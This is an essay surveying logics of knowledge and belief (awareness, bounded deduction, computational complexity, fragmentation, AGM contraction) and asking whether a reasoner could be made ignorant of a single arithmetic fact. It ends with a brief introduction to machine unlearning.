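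The physician and the investor at least show how people can act sensibly on a known gap in their knowledge without closing it, by handing the decision to someone else. The mathematician could likewise pass questions about primes to a colleague, as long as the colleague's answers did not reveal the fact about 333. None of this applies to a reasoner instructed not to work out whether 333 is prime, because the instruction contains the question and so makes the reasoner aware of it.

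### Where the awareness set comes from

In the logics so far, whoever builds the model writes down the awareness set. This shows that a reasoner can lack one consequence of its knowledge without contradiction, but it doesn't explain how the reasoner would come to have that gap, or keep it while calculating, reading and talking to colleagues. Kubono and Tojo acknowledge that their logic describes only what the students know after they have finished reasoning, and leaves out cases such as a chess player who knows the rules but misses a checkmate because there are too many moves to search.

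According to Huang and Kwast, *What Awareness Isn't* (Konolige 1986) suggests two processes that could underlie awareness. Awareness could be a filter, so that the agent derives every consequence of its beliefs and discards those outside the awareness set. This is useless for an exclusion, because the mathematician would have to derive the fact about 333 in order to discard it. Alternatively, the agent could avoid any line of reasoning that requires deriving a sentence outside the set. An exclusion needs something like this, but the mathematician would have to recognise such a line before reaching the end of it, and the awareness set provides no method for doing so.

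More recent models derive the awareness set from an agent's explicit beliefs. *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, by Lorini and Song, gives each agent a belief base, which is the set of sentences it actually holds. The agent explicitly believes these sentences and implicitly believes whatever follows from them and the agents' shared assumptions. It is aware of a basic statement if that statement occurs anywhere in the base. Giordani also starts from a database of explicit beliefs and defines implicit belief as what follows from it. In both models, an agent can be aware of a question and implicitly believe the answer without explicitly believing it. To keep a mathematician unaware of whether 333 is prime, the designer has to remove every sentence containing the statement "333 is prime" from the mathematician's belief base.

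Lorini and Song's logic also allows agents to add sentences to their belief bases, so they can lose this kind of unawareness very easily. Suppose a pupil remarks that 333 is either prime or not prime. The remark contains no information about arithmetic, but if the mathematician adds it to their belief base, "333 is prime" will occur there and they will be aware of the question.

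## Bounded deduction: conclusions too costly to reach

A mathematician who has just heard the question about 333 is aware of it but may still not know the answer, because deriving it from the rules of arithmetic takes some work. Several logics represent that work, and they allow that a reasoner may lack the target conclusion simply because it would take too long to reach.

### Rules, procedures and impossible worlds

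In Konolige's deduction model of belief, an agent has a list of sentences and a set of inference rules, and believes whatever it can derive from the list with those rules. The rules are sound, so they never lead from truth to falsehood, but they may be incomplete, so that the agent cannot derive some consequences however long it tries. Suppose a mathematician lacks the rule that a product of two whole numbers above 1 is not prime. Then they cannot use 3 × 111 = 333 to conclude that 333 is not prime, but they cannot use 5 × 67 = 335 to rule out 335 either, since an ordinary rule covers infinitely many cases. A designer could instead keep the rule and add "except for 333", and it would still be sound, but every other rule that leads to the conclusion that 333 is not prime would need the same exception.

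Halpern and Pucella describe a case in which a missing rule does keep something hidden. Security researchers often assume an eavesdropper who can split a bundle of messages into its parts and decrypt a message with the right key, but has no rule for decrypting one without it. The eavesdropper reads all the unencrypted traffic but never learns what an encrypted message contains, unless the key turns up in another bundle. This result depends on the assumption that there is no other way to decrypt the message, whereas a real eavesdropper can look for one.

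Konolige's model is a special case of algorithmic knowledge, in which the agent has a procedure that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any sentence. The agent knows exactly the sentences for which the procedure returns "Yes". A procedure that tries dividing by 2 and then stops has only a general limit, like the child who has not learned division. The definition also permits a procedure that is right about every number except 333, for which it returns "?". As with awareness sets, though, the definition doesn't explain where such a gap would come from.

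Impossible worlds better describe someone who has a question in mind but can't answer it. Halpern and Pucella imagine Alice, who doesn't know whether a certain number is prime. She should consider two worlds possible, one where it is prime and one where it isn't, although one of them violates the laws of arithmetic. The impossible-worlds approach allows such worlds. If Alice cares about k numbers, she can start with 2ᵏ worlds, one for each combination of prime and not prime. As she calculates, she rules out more of the impossible ones.

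For 331, 333 and 337 there are eight worlds. A successful exclusion would leave two, with 331 and 337 prime in both and 333 prime in only one. Alice can't achieve this by limiting how many divisions she tries on each number. To confirm that 331 is prime, she has to try seven divisors (2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17), and the same goes for 337. For 333 she needs to try only 2 and 3. Any limit that lets her settle 331 and 337 therefore lets her settle 333 too.

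### Four approaches compared

Halpern and Pucella compare these models with awareness sets and with the simplest approach, which is to list what the agent knows. Each approach leaves the modeler with something to explain.

| Approach | The agent knows a statement if | The modeller must explain |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | It is on the agent's list | Where the list comes from |
| Awareness | It is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it | Where the awareness set comes from |
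| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's procedure returns "Yes" | Where the procedure comes from |
| Impossible worlds | It is true in every world the agent considers possible, including impossible ones | What the impossible worlds are |

In one sense all four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite list of sentences, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly those sentences. The list could cover every number below 340 except 333. In the awareness approach, though, the proof relies on an agent that considers no world possible. Every sentence is then trivially true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what it knows.

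If the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world, the approaches give different results. Lists and procedures are unaffected, because they don't depend on worlds. With awareness sets or impossible worlds, the agent can no longer know a contradiction. An agent who knows that it knows a statement must also know the statement itself if the model uses impossible worlds, but not if it uses awareness sets, because the agent may be aware of the sentence "I know the statement" without being aware of the statement.

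The awareness and impossible-worlds approaches differ more once probabilities are added. In the awareness approach, logically equivalent statements still get the same probability, so "333 is prime" gets 0, just as it does in the standard model. With impossible worlds, a mathematician who has noticed only that 333 is odd can give a probability of one third to the worlds where it is prime. But this approach rules out very little. The probabilities of a statement and its negation can add up to more or less than 1, and the only usual law left is that each probability lies between 0 and 1. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that some attempts to avoid omniscience merely replace it with another idealization, while others give up logical competence altogether.

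### Who knows it after three steps

Rasmussen wants to avoid both mistakes. A reasoner with limited resources need not know even the simple consequences of what it knows, but it should be able to work some of them out.

A model that describes only what an agent believes at one moment can hardly accommodate both points. If the agent's beliefs are closed under one easy step, they are closed under any number of easy steps, because the result of each step is also a belief. The agent then believes everything that any chain of easy steps can reach. If its beliefs are not closed under easy steps, the model has no way to distinguish a competent reasoner from a hopeless one. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, also criticize existing impossible-worlds models. They propose modelling what an agent can infer within n steps, as well as what it already believes.

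Suppose Ana and Ben each believe four things:

- The digits of 333 add up to 9.
- If the digits of 333 add up to 9, then 9 divides 333.
- If 9 divides 333, then 3 divides 333.
- If 3 divides 333, then 333 is not prime.

Their only rule is modus ponens, and each use of it counts as one step.

1. 9 divides 333.
2. 3 divides 333.
3. 333 is not prime.

Ana can take two deductive steps (n = 2) and Ben can take three (n = 3). Ana knows that 3 divides 333 but has not yet concluded that 333 is not prime. Ben knows that it is not prime because he can take the third step.

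Limiting how many steps Ana can take in one sitting may not keep her from learning that 333 is not prime. If she remembers overnight that 3 divides 333, she needs only one more step the next day, so the limit would have to apply to her whole life. Her ignorance also depends on what she already knows. If she knows that 333 cannot be prime if 9 divides it, she reaches the conclusion in two steps. Mathematicians often learn shortcuts like this, and each one reduces the number of steps needed to reach some conclusions. The limit also keeps Ana from showing in the same way that 351 is not prime, even though nobody objected to her knowing that.

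*Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki 2017) develops two logics of this kind. In one, a reasoning step is a move from one world to another. The other uses impossible worlds, and Solaki extends it to track the resources that reasoning consumes. Limiting resources is more realistic than limiting the number of steps, because some steps are much harder than others, but it is no more selective.

### Knowledge a reasoner can use

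The deductions considered so far take very little time or memory. Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and some problems it studies require far more than any physical reasoner could have. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that it helps to distinguish knowledge a person can use from knowledge that is merely implied.

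Theorists usually call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the problem's size n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes about n² steps, or a million steps for thousand-digit numbers. The reverse task, finding the prime factors of an n-digit number, takes roughly 2ⁿ steps by trying every possible divisor. The fastest method Aaronson could cite in 2011 takes far fewer, roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n, but is still inefficient.

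Aaronson takes an example from Stalnaker. If someone asks whether 43 × 37 is 1591, you can probably check it quickly, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. If they ask for the prime factors of 1591, you probably can't answer so easily, even though both answers contain the same information. His explanation is that knowing is often knowing how. A person who "knows" such things has a method that answers an infinite family of questions in a reasonable time, and someone can have a fast method for multiplying without one for factoring.

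Treating knowledge as the ability to compute functions has a logical advantage. If knowledge instead consists of true sentences, closing it under deduction makes the agent omniscient. In 1965 Alan Cobham found axioms for efficient computation that don't have this effect. They start from simple operations, including addition and multiplication, and add ways of combining them. For instance, anyone who can compute f and g efficiently can also compute f(g(x)) efficiently. The smallest set of functions that satisfies the axioms is exactly the set computable in polynomial time, so an agent can have every ability the axioms imply and still be unable to compute most functions.

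Aaronson's account also explains why only some primes count as "known". In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The first prime larger than that" also specifies exactly one number, and a program could eventually find it, but nobody would call it known. He suggests this is because there is an efficient way to write out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, but no proven efficient way to find the next prime.

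Aaronson raises several objections to his own proposal. One that is especially awkward for an exclusion is that a single question belongs to many families, and how hard it looks depends on the family. "Is 432,150 composite?" looks hard as a question about a large number and trivial as a question about a number that ends in 0. Another objection is that complexity theory describes how the resources needed grow as questions get larger, so it is little help with one fixed question. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take 10⁶⁰ steps, but the theory treats that number as a constant because the board never grows. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory is not close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

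### Factors that a public number fixes

Computers can test whether a number is prime in polynomial time, even when the number is very long, but finding its factors can be much harder. Suppose someone multiplies two secret primes, each several hundred digits long, and publishes the product. Anyone can quickly confirm that the product is not prime. The product also determines the two primes, so finding them requires no further evidence about the world, but it may still be infeasible. Much of the cryptography on the internet has relied on this difficulty.

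This is nearly what an exclusion requires. The reasoner is good at arithmetic, can test any number for primality, and lacks only the two factors. But this selectivity comes from number theory, so the designer can only choose a secret from problems that are already hard, and can't make 333 one of them.

Even hard factors can leak through a nearby question. A reasoner who can't factor 1591 or 1739 might innocently ask for their greatest common divisor. Euclid's method replaces the larger number with the remainder after division by the smaller, again and again:

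- 1739 − 1591 = 148
- 1591 − 10 × 148 = 111
- 148 − 111 = 37
- 111 = 3 × 37, with no remainder

The answer is 37, which is a factor of both. The method remains fast for numbers with thousands of digits, so if two people publish products that share a secret prime, anyone can work out all their primes.

### How firm the limits are

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. Most beliefs about what is infeasible to compute are conjectures, supported mainly by the fact that many clever people have tried and failed to find a faster method.

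In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann about the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. Trying every string of symbols would work in principle, but for n = 1000 the universe would run out of usable energy before the search finished. Gödel asked whether a much faster method exists. Aaronson recognises this as the question now known as P versus NP, which is whether a computer can find solutions in polynomial time to every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P = NP, and the method is fast in practice as well as in theory, a capable reasoner could feasibly derive any conclusion that has a reasonably short proof. Nearly all experts assume that P ≠ NP, but the question is still open.

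A related conjecture fell in October 2026. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some way of making n variables true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which offers three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The exponential time hypothesis, from 1999, held that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed c above 0. An OpenAI model refuted it. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm handles n variables and m conditions in time

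(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O stands for constants that don't depend on n or m. Because log log n / √log n approaches zero as n grows, the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, Anthropic released its own paper, and two researchers soon posted simpler proofs.

The algorithm has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it only does exhaustive search on inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions), which includes every input that could fit in a computer's memory. Fortnow adds that the algorithm provides nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that results which depended on the hypothesis may still be true. So if a designer had relied on the hypothesis to hide the answer to a 3-SAT problem, the answer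 would still be hidden, but the designer would have one less reason to think it was safe.

Progress of this kind is also hard to predict. Fortnow reported in *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems earlier that month. These were under a tenth of the problems it had given its AI, and none brought P versus NP closer to a solution. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he recalls writing in 2022 that an AI able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was a long way off. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. Most hard problems may well remain unsolved after the next such release, but a designer needs one particular problem to remain unsolved, and Fortnow has given up predicting which will be solved next.

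### Found and then withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, while trying out models it had not yet released, had discovered weaknesses in certain encryption methods now in use online. These are mathematical flaws that, the companies said, "have always existed". They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

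The weaknesses always followed from mathematics, but for years the difficulty of finding them kept them hidden, until the researchers succeeded. The companies are now withholding conclusions that have already been derived. In July, Anthropic had made the opposite choice about two other attacks its researchers had found, publishing them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected any system in use.

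Secrecy also does little to stop others from deriving the same thing. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could, and any rival can learn from the announcement that there is something to find. The companies seem to expect this, since they note that American laboratories are not the only ones and are moving their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. They are also strengthening safeguards to prevent their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, though a model that refuses to help might still know how to carry out an attack.

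As a reasoner becomes more capable, the easy conclusions come within its reach first, and 333 is among the easiest. If P ≠ NP, some answers will probably stay out of reach of even the most capable physical reasoner, but mathematics determines which ones. A reasoner close to logical omniscience could derive almost any conclusion a designer might want to exclude, so the designer could prevent this only with a limit aimed at that particular conclusion.

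## Fragmented belief: premises that are never put together

A limit could stop a reasoner from drawing a particular conclusion by keeping the premises for it apart. The reasoner would hold every premise and could use each one, but never all of them in the same line of thought. People often fail to combine what they know, though usually not on purpose.

### Nassau Street and the railway

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis describes an example from his own life. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs could not all be true. But he never used all three at once. In some situations he relied on a set of beliefs in which the street ran east-west and the railway was parallel to it, and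 in others on a set in which the railway ran north-south and the street was parallel to that. Lewis called these sets fragments. Each was consistent. When he put them together, he changed his mind at once and decided that both the street and the railway ran roughly northeast-southwest.

On Lewis's account, a person believes whatever is true according to at least one fragment, so they can believe two statements without believing their conjunction. They believe anything that follows from a single belief, because it is true according to the same fragment as that belief. But they may not believe a conclusion that needs two premises, because it may not be true according to any fragment.

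Lewis wanted to explain how people with contradictory beliefs avoid believing everything, since in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. Stalnaker used fragments to explain why people miss consequences of their beliefs, even when the beliefs are consistent.

Fagin and Halpern's 1985 logic of local reasoning formalizes this idea. Each fragment is the set of worlds it does not rule out. An agent believes a statement if it is true in every world of at least one fragment, and implicitly believes it if it is true in every world that all the fragments share. Three worlds are enough to model a mathematician who believes both premises about 333 but not the conclusion.

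| World | "3 × 111 = 333" | "If 3 × 111 = 333, then 333 is not prime" | "333 is not prime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | True | True | True |
| b | True | False | False |
| c | False | True | False |

The mathematician's first fragment contains worlds a and b, and the second contains a and c. The equation is true throughout the first fragment and the conditional is true throughout the second, so the mathematician believes both. But "333 is not prime" is false in b and in c, so it isn't true throughout either fragment. The mathematician believes it only implicitly, because it is true in a, the only world in both fragments.

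Worlds b and c look impossible, since arithmetic could not have been different. Stalnaker answers that some sentences have different meanings in those worlds. In his view, nobody can fail to believe a mathematical truth, but people can fail to realize that a particular sentence expresses one. Bjerring and Tang's *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (2023) uses the name "Stalnakerian strategy" for combining fragmented belief with ignorance of what sentences express.

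### A decision theory for divided minds

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) builds a theory of rational choice on this idea. In its opening example, Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within Watson's easy reach. Looking at the note is surely reasonable. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a credence of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and looking at the note as a small waste of effort.

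Elga and Rayo show that the problem with closing Watson's beliefs under easy steps remains if he instead has credences that respect obvious implications but can otherwise break the rules of probability. With such credences, for instance, he should not be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. If A obviously implies B, and B obviously implies C, then cr(A) ≤ cr(B) ≤ cr(C), so Watson would have to be at least as confident in the end of any chain of obvious steps as in its start, however long the chain.

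Their solution is to give one person several credence functions, each of them coherent. An access table pairs each function with a choice condition, which is a type of situation in which the person acts on that function. Suppose two people are trying to complete a six-letter word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. The other person's table includes these rows:

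| Choice condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word spelled D-R-E-A-M-T |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | High |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | Low |

A rational person maximizes expected utility according to the row for their current condition. Elga and Rayo hold that what somebody believes depends on the whole table, so the low credence in the second row doesn't mean that the person doubts the spelling. This person would spell "dreamt" correctly in an essay.

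The table also represents logical competence. Elga and Rayo call a sentence salient if the person is attending to it. In each condition, the person's credences must respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" as they apply to the salient sentences. Someone who attends to a long sentence without attending to its parts may miss what it implies. When the person turns to the parts, every row of the table is updated to include the obvious logical facts about them.

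Elga and Rayo illustrate this with a bet. Let S mean that it is sunny and W that it is windy, and write & for "and", ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not". For £5, Watson can buy a bet that pays £100 if this sentence is true:

((S & ¬W) ∨ S) & (¬(W & S) & ((S & W) ∨ W))

If he gives the sentence a credence of one half, he expects to gain 0.5 × £100 − £5 = £45 by buying the bet, so he should prefer buying it to turning it down, though he can also think before deciding.

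1. He attends to "S" and "¬W", which makes it available to him that "S & ¬W" is true exactly when it is sunny and not windy.
2. He attends to "S & ¬W" and "S", and sees that the first half of the sentence is true exactly when it is sunny.
3. He works through the second half in the same way and finds that it is true exactly when it is windy and not sunny.
4. The whole sentence would therefore require it to be both sunny and not sunny. His credence in it falls to 0 in every row, and he declines the bet.

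Choosing what to think about next is also a decision, and the same rule applies to it. Watson could think about a happy childhood memory instead, but he wants the money and expects to learn something from the next part of the sentence.

This part of the theory leaves some room for an exclusion, because a mathematician who expects to gain nothing by thinking about 333 may rationally never do so. The updating rule leaves less room, because any insight the mathematician has changes every row, so thinking gradually removes the divisions. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, finds that rule too demanding, since Watson would decline the bet even if only his current row had changed. Under a weaker rule that requires only the current row to change, divisions last longer, but a mathematician who works out the answer about 333 in one situation still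 knows it in that situation.

### What division is good for

Egan also defends fragmentation more generally. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, a friend is watching a film when a thunderstorm cuts off power to the house. The friend decides to check email instead and goes upstairs to turn on the computer. When it doesn't start, the friend is embarrassed, which suggests that they knew all along that computers need electricity. They had not used that knowledge when deciding what to do.

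Egan argues that merely allowing contradictions into a single body of beliefs would not explain such cases. Lewis's behavior fitted one consistent map of Princeton in some situations and a different consistent map in others. He did not act as if he thought the town's geography was impossible.

Fragmentation can even be useful. If some of a person's beliefs come from an unreliable source, keeping them separate limits how far their errors can spread to the person's other beliefs and behavior. A limited mind also saves effort by using only the beliefs a task requires. For example, someone driving around Baltimore doesn't need their beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick.

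Neither advantage gives a mathematician much reason to stay ignorant about 333. The premises are as reliable as any in mathematics, so there is no need to keep them apart from other beliefs in case they are wrong. Ignoring 333 saves effort only until a task depends on it.

Seth Yalcin compares a fragmented mind to an atlas, from which a person picks different maps for different purposes. He and Daniel Hoek have developed models in which people believe things relative to questions. They treat a question as a partition of the possible worlds into groups, one for each answer. "What is 3 × 111?" and "Is 333 prime?" divide the worlds differently, so a mathematician could have a settled view on the first and none on the second, which is about as selective as an exclusion could be. But some questions divide the worlds more finely than others, and every complete answer to "Which numbers below 340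 are prime?" contains an answer to "Is 333 prime?"

### Whether fragments explain anything

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments correspond to anything in human psychology. Whether someone retrieves a memory depends on cues, and on how recently and how often they have retrieved it. A person might remember the capital of Oregon when shown the letters "Sal" but not without them. Two memories in the same memory system can have different cues, so the boundary between two fragments need not match any division that psychologists have found.

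Norby also argues that the theory is trivial. It predicts that people will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active, but its only account of an active fragment is one whose beliefs the person is disposed to act on. The prediction then amounts to saying that people act on a belief when they are disposed to. A weaker claim, that people act on each belief in some circumstances, does not distinguish believing from playing along. If a friend complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat, you may know that the tooth isn't gold and still talk as if it were, to keep the conversation moving.

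*Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) offers a partial reply. Access tables describe what information a person can use and when, without specifying the mechanism, just as ordinary decision theory doesn't specify what produces credences in the brain. A phone book sorted by number contains the same entries as one sorted by name, but only the first lets someone quickly find who has a given number. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with very narrow conditions would only list dispositions, so they ask for conditions broad enough to describe a person's behavior systematically.

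This is a reasonable defense of the tables as descriptions of people, but it does not help a designer much, because the designer has to build the mechanism that the tables leave out. An exclusion would also need a very narrow condition, such as "doing arithmetic, except where the result would show that 333 is not prime", which describes what the designer wants but not how to get it.

### Omniscience inside each fragment

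Bjerring and Tang grant that minds are fragmented and that logical ignorance is ignorance about sentences. They object that each fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so the standard model's omniscience still holds within it. If somebody knows, within one fragment, that certain premises are true and that certain rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, that fragment contains everything derivable from the premises by those rules. Two premises and a couple of simple rules are enough to produce theorems too complicated for any ordinary person to recognize.

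A defender of fragmentation could reply that minds are so finely divided that no fragment contains even a few premises together with the rules. But then the theory could no longer predict that someone who knows that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, will conclude that it has many fountains. A defender could also reply that people can know a rule in general without recognizing every instance of it. Bjerring and Tang answer that people usually miss an instance because they have not grasped the form of the sentences, but the person in their argument fully understands the sentences.

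Elga and Rayo could reply that the conclusion is not salient. Bjerring and Tang find this hard to believe when the person is already attending to the rule and to all the parts of the conclusion. Elga and Rayo do call their account a toy model, and expect that what real people find obvious is too messy to describe concisely in mathematics.

The objection is especially serious for an exclusion. To establish that 331 is prime, a mathematician needs the definition of a prime and the rules of multiplication in the same fragment. On Stalnaker's model, that fragment also contains the fact that 333 is not prime. If the designer puts the definition in one fragment and the rules of multiplication in another, neither fragment is enough to test any number. The model with three worlds avoided this difficulty only because its fragments contained single sentences about 333 instead of general rules.

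According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, limits on how a system processes information explain these failures better than fragments do. The article describes a machine that has a fixed time to transform one formula into another by a rule of inference. The machine can get from the first formula to the second, and from the second to the third, but runs out of time when it tries to get from the first to the third, even though nothing in it is divided into fragments. The article also applies this explanation to Lewis. If one of his fragments included the beliefs that the street ran east-west and that the railway was parallel to it, that fragment also implied that the railway did not run north-south. Yet he may never have been disposed to say so, or to act on it, in any situation.

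In the 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz looks for an alternative to both fragments and impossible worlds. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, which takes the same reasoning as casting out nines. She already knew every step, so he concludes that she had lacked access to the result, not information. He thinks impossible worlds misdescribe such cases. For example, when he makes a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him, it is hard to say what the impossible situation in which the move was safe would be like, such as whether the opponent's bishop would be unable to move.

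Schwarz finds fragments more promising, though still too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but fail with seven or eight. Information may also be badly indexed, or stored in a format hard to convert into the one needed. He is not sure any simple general theory can cover all this. These obstacles might keep a player from seeing a long combination in chess, but the conclusion about 333 needs only two premises, which any expert in arithmetic can combine.

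### Routing questions between fragments

Most fragmentation in people is unintentional. Lewis never decided to keep his beliefs about the street separate from his beliefs about the railway, and he would probably have noticed the conflict once asked to draw both on a map with north marked. A question that needs both fragments tends to bring them together. Language models may also learn two facts separately and then be asked a question that needs both. To keep the fragments apart on purpose, something would have to decide which fragment to use for each question and block questions that need both.

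*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* recounts Stalnaker's thought experiment about a simple machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. If the numbers are 1571 and 1591, both components register "odd", which implies that the sum is even. But the machine can't use that fact until someone adds a third component that combines the two results.

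Leaving out the third component is a general limit because it hides whether each sum is odd or even. To hide only that 3162, the sum of 1571 and 1591, is even, the designer would need a switch that disconnects the third component whenever the two numbers add up to 3162. The switch could use a list of pairs, but the list would have to include 1571 and 1591, 1570 and 1592, and more than 1,500 other pairs of positive whole numbers with the same sum. A switch that adds the numbers instead would produce 3162, whose last digit shows that it is even.

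A router for the mathematician would involve the same choice. If it only checks for the words "333" and "prime", it lets through a student's question about how many primes there are below 340. If it checks what each question depends on, the router itself has to reason about 333. It might block any question that depends on whether 333 is prime without determining the answer. But it also has to stop the mathematician from subtracting 3 from 3 × 112 and noticing what the result implies. To recognize that this calculation shows whether 333 is prime, the router would have to determine that 333 is a multiple of 3.

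The router could be outside the mathematician. In an organization, a manager who knows both parts of a secret can decide which employees may talk to each other. The designer of a single reasoner could do something similar in advance, since the designer already knows that 333 is not prime. Elga and Rayo's theory allows for this, because the theorist describing Watson calculates the expected utility of each thought, so Watson doesn't have to. A designer could give the mathematician a disposition never to attend to both premises together, without giving the mathematician a reason. The designer would then have to foresee every train of thought that leads to 333, including those that only a better mathematician than the designer would think of.

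## Contraction: what must be forgotten to lose one conclusion

A designer who cannot stop a reasoner from combining two premises could remove one of them. Logicians call this contraction, which means giving up beliefs so that a chosen statement no longer follows from the rest. The standard theory, known as AGM, comes from a 1985 article by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. It describes how a rational person would stop believing one thing while giving up as little else as possible, which is close to what an exclusion requires.

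### Giving up one premise of two

Nebel (1989), in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision*, uses the example of someone who believes that a device is working and that, if it is working, its output is 5 volts. Together these beliefs imply that the output is 5 volts. The person cannot give up that conclusion without also giving up one of the two beliefs, and logic does not determine which.

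The theory's central definition covers all such choices. A remainder of a set of beliefs A, with respect to a statement p, is a subset of A that does not imply p, but would imply it if it regained any other belief from A. The remainder set A ⊥ p contains all the remainders. If a stands for "the device is working" and b for "the output is 5 volts", there are two:

{a, a → b} ⊥ b = { {a}, {a → b} }

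AGM applies this definition to a deductively closed set K, which contains everything that a person's beliefs imply. A selection function γ picks out the best remainders, and the person keeps whatever those have in common:

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that no contraction can remove a logical truth, because every set of beliefs implies it. If the truths of arithmetic count as logical truths, a mathematician can't give up "333 is not prime". Applying the theory to 333 therefore requires treating arithmetical truths as ordinary beliefs that a mathematician could lack.

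The choice of remainders greatly affects how much the mathematician forgets. Nebel shows that if the mathematician keeps only the beliefs common to all the remainders, the only old beliefs left are those that follow from "333 is prime". The mathematician would lose even "2 + 2 = 4", and keep only weaker statements such as "333 is prime or 2 + 2 = 4".

Keeping one whole remainder has the opposite fault. Take any unrelated statement, such as "it is raining in Lima". The mathematician's old beliefs included both "333 is not prime, or it is raining in Lima" and "333 is not prime, or it is not raining in Lima", because each follows from "333 is not prime". Together they imply that 333 is not prime, so each remainder contains exactly one of them. If the mathematician then came to believe that 333 is prime, their beliefs would now imply an answer to whether it is raining in Lima.

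A sensible selection lies between these extremes. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so that a person gives up single facts before laws of nature.

Contracting a closed set also leaves many beliefs about the target, p. *Belief Revision Theory* (Fouillard, Taha and colleagues, 2026) includes a computer-checked proof that every remainder contains "if p, then s" for every old belief s. If p is false, the conditional is automatically true, so adding it to a remainder cannot rule out that p is false. A remainder is as large as possible, so it already contains the conditional.

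A mathematician who contracts in this way would still believe "if 333 is not prime, then 3 × 111 = 333". If a pupil mentioned that 333 is not prime, the mathematician would regain every belief they had given up.

The principle of recovery, which says that everything returns in this way, is the most disputed part of the theory. Suppose you read that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learn that the book is a novel and stop believing that she had any children. Later a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. You shouldn't conclude that she had both a son and a daughter, but recovery implies that you would.

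### Several derivations at once

Recovery can fail if the theory starts from a belief base, a set of only those beliefs that a person holds independently of their other beliefs. Removing a basic belief also removes anything that depended on it. Belief bases also make it easier to see what happens when the target conclusion can be derived in several ways.

Suppose a mathematician's base contains these five beliefs:

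1. 3 × 111 = 333.
2. The digits of 333 add up to 9.
3. If 3 × 111 = 333, then 3 divides 333.
4. If the digits of 333 add up to 9, then 3 divides 333.
5. If 3 divides 333, then 333 is not prime.

A kernel is a set of beliefs that implies the target but no longer does if any one of them is removed. Here one kernel contains beliefs 1, 3 and 5, and the other contains beliefs 2, 4 and 5. To lose the target, the mathematician must give up at least one belief from each kernel. Giving up belief 5 is enough, since it belongs to both. Otherwise the mathematician must give up either 1 or 3, and also either 2 or 4. These options give five remainders.

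The mathematician can't lose belief 5 by removing that one sentence, although this looks like the smallest change. Belief 5 is an instance of a general rule about multiples of 3, so they would derive it again unless they gave up the whole rule too.

Under Gärdenfors's ranking, it is better to give up the particular facts, 1 and 2, than the rules. But these facts also follow from the general rules of multiplication and addition, and arithmetic has hardly any isolated facts to give up.

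Facts about people are different, because no general rule determines who somebody's father is. Most research on removing knowledge from language models concerns facts of this kind.

### Deep unlearning

Machine unlearning removes certain information from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Developers may need it to comply with privacy or copyright law. Many methods train the model only against the target fact, leaving it with other facts that imply the target.

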